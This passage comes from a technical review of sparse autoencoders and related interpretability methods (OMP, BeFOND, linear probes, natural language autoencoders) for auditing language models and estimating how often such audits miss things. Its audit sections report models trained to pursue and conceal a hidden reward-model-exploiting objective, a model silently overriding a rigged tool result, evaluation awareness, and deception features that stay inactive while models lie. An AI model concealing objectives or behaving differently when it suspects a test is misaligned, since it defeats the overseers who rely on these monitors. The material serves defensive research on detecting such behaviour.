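Dictionaries for real language models probably lie between these cases. Chanin reports that trained SAEs had average cosines of 0.56 to 0.79 with the true features on the SynthSAEBench data, which provide far more examples per feature than the tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues. That range is well above the 0.2 to 0.35 at which changing the encoder was almost useless, but below the 0.93 at which FISTA did well. Running FISTA or OMP on those frozen dictionaries and counting misses and false alarms would be more informative than comparing reconstruction errors again.

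An auditor can use disagreement between encoders as a diagnostic. If OMP and the LASSO both include a feature that the SAE's encoder left out, and the feature's atom also appears in SAEs trained with other seeds, the encoder probably caused the disagreement. If the atom exists in only one SAE, its appearance in the OMP or LASSO code is weaker evidence, because any solver will use whatever atoms reduce the error.

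### Can benchmarks identify the better encoder?

Comparisons on real models depend on indirect measures because nobody knows the true features. Chanin examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection for language-model SAEs. He checked whether each test gave the same score when repeated with a new seed, whether scores rose as an SAE trained, and whether they agreed with the ground truth on synthetic data.

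Two tests that remove atoms and measure the effect on classifiers did badly. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether removing the atoms for one class harms only the classifier for that class. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures whether removing atoms for an irrelevant attribute corrects a biased classifier. When Chanin removed 500 atoms, both scores fell as training progressed, as if training made the SAE worse.

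The synthetic data confirmed the problem. At the usual setting of ten removed atoms, TPP had almost no correlation with dictionary quality. SCR's correlation was positive at that setting but −0.64 with 500 removed atoms. Even with ten removed, SCR scored a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

Sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a few atoms to detect a known concept, did better, and its scores generally rose with the quality of the dictionary. The most reliable version uses 113 datasets instead of five. With five atoms per concept, a difference of about 0.8 percentage points between two single runs is meaningful, compared with 1.2 points for the five-dataset version. However, when the concept was a single synthetic feature and the classifier could use 16 atoms, nearly every SAE scored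 above 99%, although their dictionaries differed widely in quality.

Small changes in design are harder still to judge. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures could reliably separate the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best for each seed. A developer who compared one run of each variant could easily choose an encoder that scored best only because of its random seed.

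Even the best of these tests can miss false alarms, which matter to an audit. A sparse-probing classifier sets its own threshold on each atom's coefficient, so it can ignore weak activity that a monitor would count as a false alarm. An encoder that reports hundreds of spurious weak features can therefore score as well as one that reports only the features that are present.

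## Why are rare features missed even by good encoders?

Good encoders can miss rare features because training may never produce atoms for them. The recovery theorems concern one activation and one dictionary, so they don't depend on how often a feature occurs. If the dictionary has a good atom for a feature, OMP or the LASSO can detect it equally well whether it appears once in a billion tokens or on every second one.

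### What an atom for a rare feature is worth

Suppose a feature is active on one token in 100,000, with strength 5. If no atom represents it, the average squared error rises by 5² ÷ 100,000 = 0.00025. Suppose also that a common feature points in a slightly different direction on one token in 100, where its usual atom leaves an error of length 0.2. An atom for this variant would reduce the average squared error by 0.2² ÷ 100 = 0.0004. If an SAE has only one spare atom, training lowers the error more by using it for the variant, even though an auditor would learn almost nothing new from that atom.

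A sparsity penalty does little to prevent this. On those tokens, the variant's atom replaces the usual atom rather than adding to it, so the number of active atoms stays the same. If the common feature has strength 1, the coefficient needed rises only from 1 to about 1.02. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.1, the variant's atom still lowers the training loss by about 0.00038, compared with 0.00025 for the rare feature.

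A rare feature also provides few training examples. The feature above appears about 80,000 times in eight billion training tokens, but only about 60 times in six million. A feature that appears on one token in a million would appear about 8,000 times in the larger set and 6 times in the smaller.

Sixty labelled examples would be plenty to find a feature's direction. Suppose each example also contains an unexplained part, equal in length to the feature and pointing in a random direction. The average of 60 examples would then have a cosine of about 0.99 with the feature, and the average of six would reach about 0.93. Real examples come from similar contexts, so their unexplained parts would cancel less well. But an SAE has no labels, and an atom moves only on tokens where it is active. Before it can average the right examples, it must already respond to them more than to everything else.

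### How rare is too rare?

The best-known measurements come from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million atoms on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. They picked 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables. For each concept, they gave the model a prompt naming it and selected the five most active features. The model then described those features, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

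A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency in the training text was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live atoms (atoms that are ever active). The largest SAE had only about 12 million live atoms, so its threshold was slightly below one token in 12 million. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live atoms, the curves of this chance against frequency nearly coincided for all three SAEs.

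By this rule, a dictionary needs roughly 100,000 live atoms to have an even chance of containing a feature that appears on one token in 100,000, and about a billion for one that appears once in a billion tokens. Templeton and colleagues expected that the training data would have to grow in proportion to the number of atoms. Since compute depends on the product of the two, finding a feature ten times rarer would take about 100 times as much compute.

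Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. A concept without its own feature can still appear in the code as a combination of other features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. An auditor who monitors a list of single features would miss such a combination unless somebody had thought to look for it.

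The rule may not carry over to safety concepts. Templeton and colleagues chose concepts that one unambiguous word expresses, so they could count them with a text search. A text search cannot count how often a concept such as concealing a motive appears. The SAEs' training text also closely resembled the model's, so the study could not distinguish concepts that were rare there from concepts that the model had barely learned.

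Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain why frequency matters and when more atoms might not help. In their simplest model, every feature is a single direction with the same strength, and one atom is enough to represent it. An SAE with N atoms then minimizes loss by giving one atom to each of the N most common features, so larger SAEs represent progressively rarer features.

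But some features may have several dimensions, with values that lie around a circle, for example. An SAE can keep lowering its loss by adding atoms that each cover a smaller arc of that circle. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature multidimensional and left all the others as single directions. An SAE with 100 million atoms then represented only 3 million features, because nearly all the other atoms were used for the most common one.

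They leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. The answer depends on the shapes of a model's features. The effect disappeared in some of their tests, where the points varied in their distance from the centre as well as in direction, and the SAEs stopped gaining from extra atoms early on. Their model also assumes that different features lie at right angles, which superposition rules out.

Larger dictionaries can also have less reliable features. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on image models with pairs of pictures that differed in exactly one attribute. Larger dictionaries matched human labels better statistically, but their matched features tended to respond less reliably when the attribute changed. Moderate sizes gave the best balance. If language models behave similarly, adding atoms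 until a rare feature appears could reduce the reliability of features an auditor already uses.

### Atoms that never fire

Part of a dictionary is often wasted on dead atoms, which ordinary training cannot revive because their coefficients are always zero. In Templeton and colleagues' three SAEs, about 2% of the atoms were dead in the smallest, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. An eightfold increase in dictionary size, from 4 million to 34 million atoms, therefore raised the number of live atoms only about 4.4 times.

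Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced much of this to the starting point of training. If μ is the average activation, an atom's score before training has two parts:

wᵢ · x = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (x − μ)

The first part of the score is the same for every token. Suppose one coordinate is always near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A weight of 0.01 on that coordinate adds about 10 to the score, so the atom fires on every token, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10, so the atom never fires.

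Simon and colleagues measure the problem by γ, the length of the average activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. When they test an untrained ReLU SAE on 100,000 samples, their formula puts the share of dead atoms at

Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At γ = 1 this is about one atom in 100,000. At γ = 15, roughly the value for the protein-structure model AlphaFold3, it is 39%. TopK does much worse because the same few atoms win on every input, and 98% of the atoms for AlphaFold3 started out dead. Subtracting the average activation first brought this below 5%.

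Training with no dead atoms was possible on all the language models in the study, so an auditor of a language model can now largely avoid the waste seen in 2024. When atoms do die, the two main remedies are an auxiliary loss, which trains dead atoms to reconstruct what the live ones miss, and resampling, which gives dead atoms new weights that point towards inputs with large errors.

In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical text retrieval, an auxiliary loss cut the average number of dead atoms from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216 when 64 could be active at once. Raising the limit to 256 without the auxiliary loss reduced the number to 374. But Simon and colleagues found that the auxiliary loss still left at least 75% of atoms dead in the worst protein and vision models. The loss helps atoms whose scores are too low to make the TopK, but not those whose scores are kept below zero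 by the average activation.

A dead atom can also be hard to distinguish from a rare one. Templeton and colleagues counted an atom as dead if it did not fire for 10 million tokens. An atom for a feature that appears on average once every 10 million tokens would be silent that long 37% of the time. In *SynthSAEBench*, many atoms counted as dead at low L0 still fired occasionally, though probably because of poor training. A revival method that treats rare atoms as dead may overwrite one that an auditor needs.

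Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, control firing rates directly by adjusting each atom's bias during training so that the atom stays sparse without dying. They prove that this method recovers every feature if the data follow their statistical model and meet certain conditions. Unlike the theorems for OMP and the LASSO, this guarantee covers learning the dictionary. A variant of the method also worked well on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, where it learned more consistent features than the methods they compared it with. But an auditor cannot check whether a real model's rare features meet the proof's conditions.

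### How BeFOND infers which features are present

Keeping atoms alive does not ensure that they learn rare features. In October 2026, Vafaii and colleagues introduced BeFOND, which changes both how an SAE infers its code and how it learns its atoms. BeFOND has no encoder. It treats each feature as present or absent and stores the feature's usual strength as the length of its atom, so its atoms do not have length 1.

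For each activation, BeFOND keeps a probability rᵢ that feature i is present. The probabilities start at values learned in training, called priors, and then change over several steps. In the simplest version, with noise of variance 1, each step computes

log-odds of i = prior log-odds + dᵢ · x − ½‖dᵢ‖² − Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ) rⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other atoms j. The dot product dᵢ · x is the evidence for feature i, as in a one-pass encoder. The last term removes the part of that evidence that other features probably account for.

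For example, a rare feature might have a prior of one in 100,000 and an atom of length 5, while a common feature has a prior of one in ten and an atom of length 20. The cosine between the two atoms is 0.3. The rare feature's prior log-odds are −11.5, and half the squared length of its atom, ½‖dᵢ‖², is 12.5.

If only the common feature is present, the rare atom's dot product with the activation is 30, all of it interference. At the first step, BeFOND subtracts a tenth of this, because the common feature's initial probability is 10%. The rare feature's log-odds are then −11.5 + 30 − 12.5 − 3 = 3, so BeFOND estimates its probability at 95%. In the same step, the evidence for the common feature is strong enough to raise its probability to almost 100%. At the second step, BeFOND therefore subtracts the full 30, the rare feature's log-odds fall to −24, and the false alarm disappears.

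If both features are present, the rare atom's dot product is 55. After subtracting 30, the log-odds are 1, a probability of 73%. A one-pass encoder that used the atom as its reading vector would do worse, because it would score the rare feature at 25 when that feature is alone and at 30 when only the common feature is present. Any threshold low enough to detect the rare feature alone would therefore also produce false positives.

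This process is called explaining away. In the ambiguous case of the wet-lawn example, BeFOND gave each cause a probability of 23%, so a 20% alert threshold would have caught the sprinkler, which the best single-projection encoder missed.

BeFOND is not guaranteed to find the right explanation when atoms are long compared with the noise. Vafaii and colleagues prove that, with fixed priors, its simple version reaches the best answer that treats the features as independent if every atom is shorter than two standard deviations of the noise. The atoms in the example above are longer, so there can be several stable explanations, and BeFOND may settle on a wrong one.

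Representing features as present or absent also makes weak appearances harder to detect. If a feature appears alone at strength s, its evidence is s times the atom's length L, minus L²/2. This is negative whenever s is below L/2, so BeFOND will not report a feature that appears at less than half the strength stored in its atom. The version used in the experiments repeatedly replaces the prior with the latest probabilities, but that does not change the limit. A feature for deception that usually has strength 5 could therefore be present at strength 2 and go unreported.

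### How BeFOND learns rare features

After inferring the codes for a batch of activations, BeFOND updates the dictionary. For a single feature that overlaps no others, ordinary gradient descent shrinks the atom's error at a rate proportional to the feature's frequency ρ. After time t, the remaining share of the error is

exp(−ηρt)

where η is the learning rate. An atom for a feature on one token in 100,000 therefore improves 10,000 times more slowly than one for a feature on one token in ten.

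BeFOND uses a natural gradient, which rescales each update by how much the parameters affect the model's probability distribution. For a single feature, this means dividing the update by the feature's expected frequency. The frequencies cancel, so the remaining error becomes exp(−ηt) for both rare and common features. When features overlap, BeFOND also has to correct for how often they occur together, so it divides by a matrix instead of a single frequency.

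Most SAEs are trained with Adam, an optimiser that scales updates by the size of past gradients. Vafaii and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, Adam reduces the gap in learning speed between common and rare features only to about its square root. A 10,000-fold difference in frequency would still leave at least a 100-fold difference in learning speed.

The equal-rate theorem assumes that the codes stay fixed during each update and that the expected frequencies match the inferred ones. More importantly, even if rare and common features are learned at the same rate, the rare ones are learned from fewer examples. In batches of 4,096 tokens, a feature active on one token in 100,000 appears in about one batch in 24, usually on a single token. A faster update then moves the feature's atom towards everything unexplained on that token, including material unrelated to the feature.

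### Tests on known rare features

Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on the synthetic benchmark, which has 16,384 features, using a dictionary of 16,384 atoms so that every feature could have its own atom. They measured F1 separately for the rarest quarter of the features. The upper rows of the table are averages over three runs, and the last three rows are single runs of BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka with training changes designed to keep atoms active.

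| Method | MCC | F1 on the rarest quarter | Dead atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.19 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.65 | 0.52 | 149 |
| Iterative inference with Adam | 0.78 | 0.73 | 570 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.82 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 or 1 |
| BatchTopK, modified | 0.81 | 0.59 | 504 |
| JumpReLU, modified | 0.86 | 0.73 | 367 |
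| Matryoshka, modified | 0.84 | 0.85 | 495 |

When Vafaii and colleagues divided the features into five bands by frequency, BeFOND had the highest F1 in every band. It also had the largest share of features with a matching atom (cosine similarity above 0.8).

With 4,096 atoms, matching pursuit had poor F1 on this benchmark because it used spare steps to fit features that had no atom. When every feature had an atom, it beat all the unmodified one-pass encoders by a wide margin. The poor F1 therefore seems to come mostly from the small dictionary, and a real model may well have more features than any dictionary can hold.

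The modified one-pass encoders detect rare features better than the originals. The modified BatchTopK first reserves a place for each atom's strongest activation in the batch, then fills the remaining places as usual. The modified JumpReLU and Matryoshka use resampling. All three also use a different target L0 and lower the learning rate near the end of training. With these changes, F1 on the rarest quarter of features roughly doubled for BatchTopK and Matryoshka and nearly quadrupled for JumpReLU. One-pass encoders can therefore detect rare features quite well, and much of BeFOND's original lead came from its competitors' poorly suited training settings.

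But even the benchmark's rarest features appear on about one activation in 2,000, which is 50 times as often as the feature on one token in 100,000. This difference matters because the modified Matryoshka SAE resamples atoms that have been silent for 100 updates, or about 100,000 activations. A feature on one activation in 2,000 fires about 50 times in that period, so its atom is safe. An atom for a feature on one activation in 100,000 would have a 36% chance of staying silent for the whole period. Resampling happens about 60 times during training, so that atom would almost certainly be overwritten. An auditor who copied these settings to a language model could lose the rare features that the method seemed to protect.

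Vafaii and colleagues also removed parts of BeFOND to see which mattered. With 4,096 atoms in 256 dimensions, it had an MCC of 0.28 without interactions between atoms and 0.69 when active atoms could suppress overlapping ones. The interactions mattered less with more dimensions, because the atoms overlapped less.

One test of the learning rule compared natural gradients with ordinary ones. The full BeFOND method reached an F1 of 0.28 on the rarest quarter of features after 1,000 updates, more than either version with ordinary gradient learning reached after 100,000. One of those versions kept BeFOND's natural-gradient inference, so better inference alone was not enough. The comparison is imperfect because each version was tuned separately and several other settings differed. The table's iterative method with Adam is a stronger competitor, and its F1 of 0.73 suggests that BeFOND's benefit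 is smaller but still large.

### Results on a language model

Vafaii and colleagues then trained BeFOND on 50 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 to 524,288 atoms. They compared it with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs trained on the same amount of data, and with JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection. The larger Gemma Scope SAEs in the comparison had trained on 8 billion tokens.

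A classifier that could use only one feature averaged 78.9% accuracy on 113 tasks with BeFOND at 524,288 atoms, 77.4% with Matryoshka, and about the same with Gemma Scope. When the classifier could use five features, BeFOND's lead over BatchTopK shrank to 0.3 percentage points, less than the 0.8 points that Chanin found necessary for a meaningful difference between two single runs. Averaging over several seeds makes smaller differences detectable, but this one matters little in practice.

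BeFOND's advantage was larger on RAVEL, which tests whether changing features can alter one attribute of an entity without disturbing the others. It scored 0.827, compared with 0.748 for BatchTopK and 0.756 for Gemma Scope. Its scores also kept rising as the dictionary grew, while those of the other SAEs mostly levelled off. More inference steps generally helped on RAVEL, but classification accuracy peaked within the first few steps, so a long iterative calculation seems to add little for detecting common concepts.

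BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's single-feature accuracy after about 6 million training tokens, less than a thousandth of the number used for Gemma Scope. This is impressive for common concepts but provides little evidence about rare ones. Six million tokens contain only about 60 examples of a feature that appears on one token in 100,000, and the 113 tasks do not measure whether BeFOND learned such features. Vafaii and colleagues did not break down the Gemma results by frequency because nobody knows the true features.

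They also did not test features that represent deception, hidden goals or awareness of being evaluated. The results make BeFOND a good candidate for such a test, but do not show that it would miss fewer of those features. In their implementation, training took 12 to 14 times as long as it did for BatchTopK. Encoding with ten steps takes roughly 20 times as many multiplications as encoding in one pass.

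### Training on chosen text

An auditor who knows which subject matters can make its features less rare by selecting relevant training documents. Suppose this raises a feature's frequency from one token in 100,000 to one in 1,000. An atom for it would then reduce average squared error by 0.025 instead of 0.00025. That is far more than the 0.0004 reduction from an atom for the slight variant, if the variant stays as common as before.

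In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used this idea to build specialised SAEs. They started with an ordinary 16,384-atom SAE for the language model Gemma-2b and a 9,200-token sample from physics papers. They then used a retrieval system to find similar passages in general web text, 13.9 million tokens in all, and continued training the SAE on those passages.

Retrieval by meaning worked better than retrieval by keywords, especially on physics text in a different format. Training repeatedly on the original sample made results on that text worse, probably because the SAE learned the style of the papers. An auditor with a few transcripts of a model misbehaving should therefore use them to find more examples instead of training on them repeatedly.

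The specialised SAE covered more of the rare words in physics papers than an SAE trained further on general web text. Muhamed and colleagues counted a word as covered if it was among the ten output tokens that some feature promoted most. This test shows that the dictionary contained related features, but not how often the encoder detected them.

They also tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples. For a batch of N examples with losses Lᵢ, it is

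(1/t) · log((1/N) Σ exp(t · Lᵢ))

As t approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and as t grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose a batch has 4,096 tokens. One has a missed feature of strength 5 and a loss of 26, and the others each have a loss of 1. Under the ordinary average, the token with the missed feature has 0.02% of the influence on the next update. Its share rises to 0.3% at t = 0.1 and to over 98% at t = 0.5.

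The tilted loss would give a token that is hard to reconstruct because of noise or a formatting error as much weight as one that is hard to reconstruct because it contains a rare concept. Muhamed and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the tilted loss covers more rare concepts, while the ordinary loss gives more specialised features that allow finer control. An auditor who worries most about misses may accept this trade-off, but would have to review more false alarms.

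Their most concrete result used the ordinary loss. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender, and then removed gender-related features to correct it. Specialised SAEs, trained on 8 million tokens retrieved with five example biographies, improved accuracy on the worst-affected group by 12.5%. But gender is not a rare feature in biographies, and they used labelled data to decide how many features to remove. The experiment is better evidence for specialised training for a known subject than for the recovery of rare features.

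The method also needs examples of what the auditor is looking for. Five may be enough to start, but an auditor cannot supply any for a hidden goal they have not thought of. Examples of deception are easy to find, but most of the web text they retrieve would be about people who lie. An SAE trained on that text might learn many features for stories about lying but none for the model's own attempts to deceive.

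## What have audits found and missed, and how can the miss rate be measured?

Auditors can count their misses only if someone already knows what there was to find. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and other Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to investigate. Three teams found it, using SAE features, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth team did not, but it could only prompt the model, while the others also had its weights and training data.

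The hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the network that rates a language model's answers during training, even where those scores are mistaken. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 acquired this objective. It first trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

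In a later version of the game, Trenton Bricken and other Anthropic researchers replaced the human teams with a language-model agent. The agent could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the synthetic documents, but failed with an SAE trained without those documents. This suggests that the dictionary determined the result. The useful SAE may have mainly helped the agent search for incriminating training data, which an auditor of a real model may not have and which may not even exist.

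Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the game with an SAE trained only on generic text. Their auditing agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model and, in some runs, search its training data. The SAE did not reliably raise the agent's success rate, whichever other tools the agent had. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but the agent's reports never cited a feature for the general idea of reward-model bias. A slower encoder would probably not have helped, because the dictionary seems to have had no atom for that idea.

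These audits compared auditors with and without an SAE, or SAEs trained on different text. None compared two encoders on the same planted behaviour, so the advantage of greedy or convex inference in a realistic audit is still unmeasured.

### Sparse features in audits of production models

Sparse features have been more useful when auditors already had a suspicious transcript and wanted to explain it. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one test, the correct answer to a sum was 491, but researchers had rigged the calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict.

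Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined this case with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the model called the tool, and it contributed more to the output than a feature for numbers ending in 92 that was active on the tool's result. The model had apparently worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. This explanation needed only common features, so the dictionary was likely to contain them. The audit also started from a known event, so it did not depend on an encoder to detect the problem.

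The monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview depended on a feature encoder. It found real cases, such as a search for files about scoring, but nobody knows how many it missed.

Reading whole transcripts through sparse features is also laborious, because a transcript can contain thousands of tokens with dozens of active features on each. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls this unwieldy and proposes turn-averaged SAEs, which summarise a whole turn of a conversation instead of a single token. Averaging shortens the code but could hide a feature that is active on only a few tokens. For example, a feature that is active on only two tokens of a 500-token turn, with strength 5 on each, has an average strength of 0.02.

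One of the clearest findings from a system card did not need a dictionary. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios designed to elicit it, and said in over 80% of them that it suspected a test. Anthropic then looked for directions that represented this suspicion. Some were the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

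The behavioural test alone had given a misbehaviour rate of zero. When the researchers pushed the model's activations away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often and misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios, though most settings gave between 0 and 5%. Random directions had no such effect. Even the worst setting did not exceed the previous model's rate of about 11%, and Anthropic thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, uses this case to argue for trying simple methods first, because simple steering had worked better than more complex techniques.

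### Where simpler detectors did better

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar view after testing whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. In March 2025 it reported that ordinary linear probes on the activations did better than probes restricted to SAE features, especially on kinds of prompt that were not in the training set. No single SAE feature fit even the training examples well. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, December 2025) describes the team's wider move from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on specific safety problems, with measurable tests of progress.

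In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers under four conditions that might favour SAEs: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The first two resemble the conditions of a search for a rare feature. SAE features performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. Arora and colleagues cite this work as evidence that supervised methods often outperform sparse dictionaries.

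The equation x = Da + noise explains these results. A linear probe can read any direction in x, including whatever the dictionary leaves in the noise term, but a classifier on the code a can use only the information that survives encoding. The probe also learns from labels which direction matters, while an SAE learns directions that reduce average reconstruction error.

But both studies gave the classifiers labelled examples, so they measured how well each method detects a concept the auditor has already defined. They are not evidence against using SAEs to discover a concept that nobody thought to label. The hidden-objective game did test discovery, so the SAE's failure there is stronger evidence against that use.

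A feature's label can also cause a miss. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), Caleb DeLeeuw and colleagues had language models play a game in which lying could help them win. SAE features with automatically generated labels about deception were rarely active when the models lied. In a separate insider-trading scenario, however, the pattern of unlabelled features distinguished deceptive responses from honest ones. An auditor who selected features by their labels could have missed that difference.

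A feature labelled "deception" may detect text about deception rather than the act of deceiving, so an auditor should check it on transcripts in which the model itself deceives before relying on it.

### Descriptions in words and single neurons

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the sparse code with text. One copy of the audited model, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a short description z. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only z and produces a vector R(z). Training minimises

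‖h − R(z)‖²

averaged over many activations. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested explained 60 to 80% of the variance in activations.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept it readable by first training both copies on summaries of text and by penalising large departures from that starting point. The descriptions still contain false details, such as sentences that were not in the input. Claims are more reliable when they concern the general theme rather than specifics, and when they recur on several tokens.

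In the hidden-objective game, NLAs sometimes succeeded where the SAE had not. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the objective in 12 to 15% of runs, while agents with other tools found it in less than 3%. Even the best method missed the objective in at least 85% of runs.

The NLA had an advantage in this comparison because both of its networks started as copies of the audited model and already contained some knowledge of the invented study. The SAE had to learn its atoms from generic text that never mentioned the study. An auditor of a real model could use the same advantage, but it prevents the comparison from isolating the effect of replacing sparse codes with words.

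NLAs also indicate evaluation awareness that a model's response doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and marked the response as aware if the NLA's description of any of them referred to an evaluation. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 showed awareness on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. The rate fell when they made the prompts more realistic, as it should if it tracks evaluation awareness.

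In one test, where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA missed cases of awareness, detecting it less often than the model stated it openly. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage. If awareness is readable on 20 tokens of a 3,000-token response, a sample of 50 misses all of them about 71% of the time. Even descriptions of tokens next to the open statement did not mention awareness, so sampling was not the only problem.

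Reading every token with an NLA would take a lot of compute, because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, even for a single transcript. At the speed Mendoza-Smith measured, OMP would encode those 10,000 tokens in under a second, so even slow sparse inference can search text that is too long for an NLA to cover.

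Single neurons can be used without any new training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons in open models, without labelled examples. The selection was based on the passages that activate each neuron, automatic descriptions of those passages, and what the neuron adds to the output. The selected neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than keyword or similarity searches, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. Steering the models with these neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

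Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that other researchers had planted. SAEs are harder to compare this way because separately trained dictionaries contain different atoms. However, comparing neurons requires the original model and works best if most neurons have one clear function. Whether they do is still part of the dispute over superposition.

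| Method | What the auditor needs | Result | Main risk of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | A dictionary trained without labels | No reliable improvement in the hidden-objective game | No atom, or a misleading label |
| Linear probe | Labelled examples of the concept | Better than SAE features at detecting harmful intent | A concept that nobody labelled |
| NLA | Two further copies of the model and costly training | Objective found in 12–15% of runs, against under 3% | Tokens it does not read, or content it does not put into words |
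| Single neurons | Descriptions of existing neurons | Better than keyword search, usually worse than trained classifiers | A concept spread over many neurons |

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had also changed its focus. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

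Lindsey's reasons make miss rates more important. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If written reasoning contains less evidence, auditors will have to rely more on activations, and anything they miss there is less likely to be caught another way.

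### How many planted cases are enough?

The most direct way to measure misses is to plant known behaviours, run the audit and count how many it detects. Suppose that it detects all n of them. If the true miss rate were p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 60 trials without a miss, an auditor can claim only that the miss rate is below 4.9%. To claim a rate below 1%, the auditor needs 299 trials without a miss, and to claim one below 0.1%, about 3,000. A single miss in 60 trials raises the upper bound from 4.9% to about 7.7%.

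The trials also have to be independent, or the audit can easily overstate its evidence. Suppose an auditor plants six behaviours and tests each on ten transcripts. If the dictionary has no atom for a behaviour, the SAE will miss it on all ten. When detection is all or nothing for each behaviour, the audit has only six independent trials rather than 60, and six successes give an upper bound of 39% on the miss rate.

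For the same reason, repeated runs of the hidden-objective game measure how reliably an agent finds one objective in one model, but no number of runs can establish how often it would find other objectives.

The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in the 100 scenarios, which gave an upper bound of 3% on its rate of misbehaviour. Steering the model away from suspecting a test raised the rate above 3% in some settings. The bound was valid for a model that often suspected a test, but an auditor wants to know how the model behaves when it doesn't.

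### Finding the step that failed

A monitor based on sparse features detects a problem only if five steps succeed. The dictionary must contain a suitable atom, the encoder must activate it, and the auditor must have labelled it correctly. The atom's activation must also exceed the alert threshold, and the reviewer must recognise the problem. If each step succeeds 90% of the time when the previous ones have succeeded, the monitor catches 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of cases.

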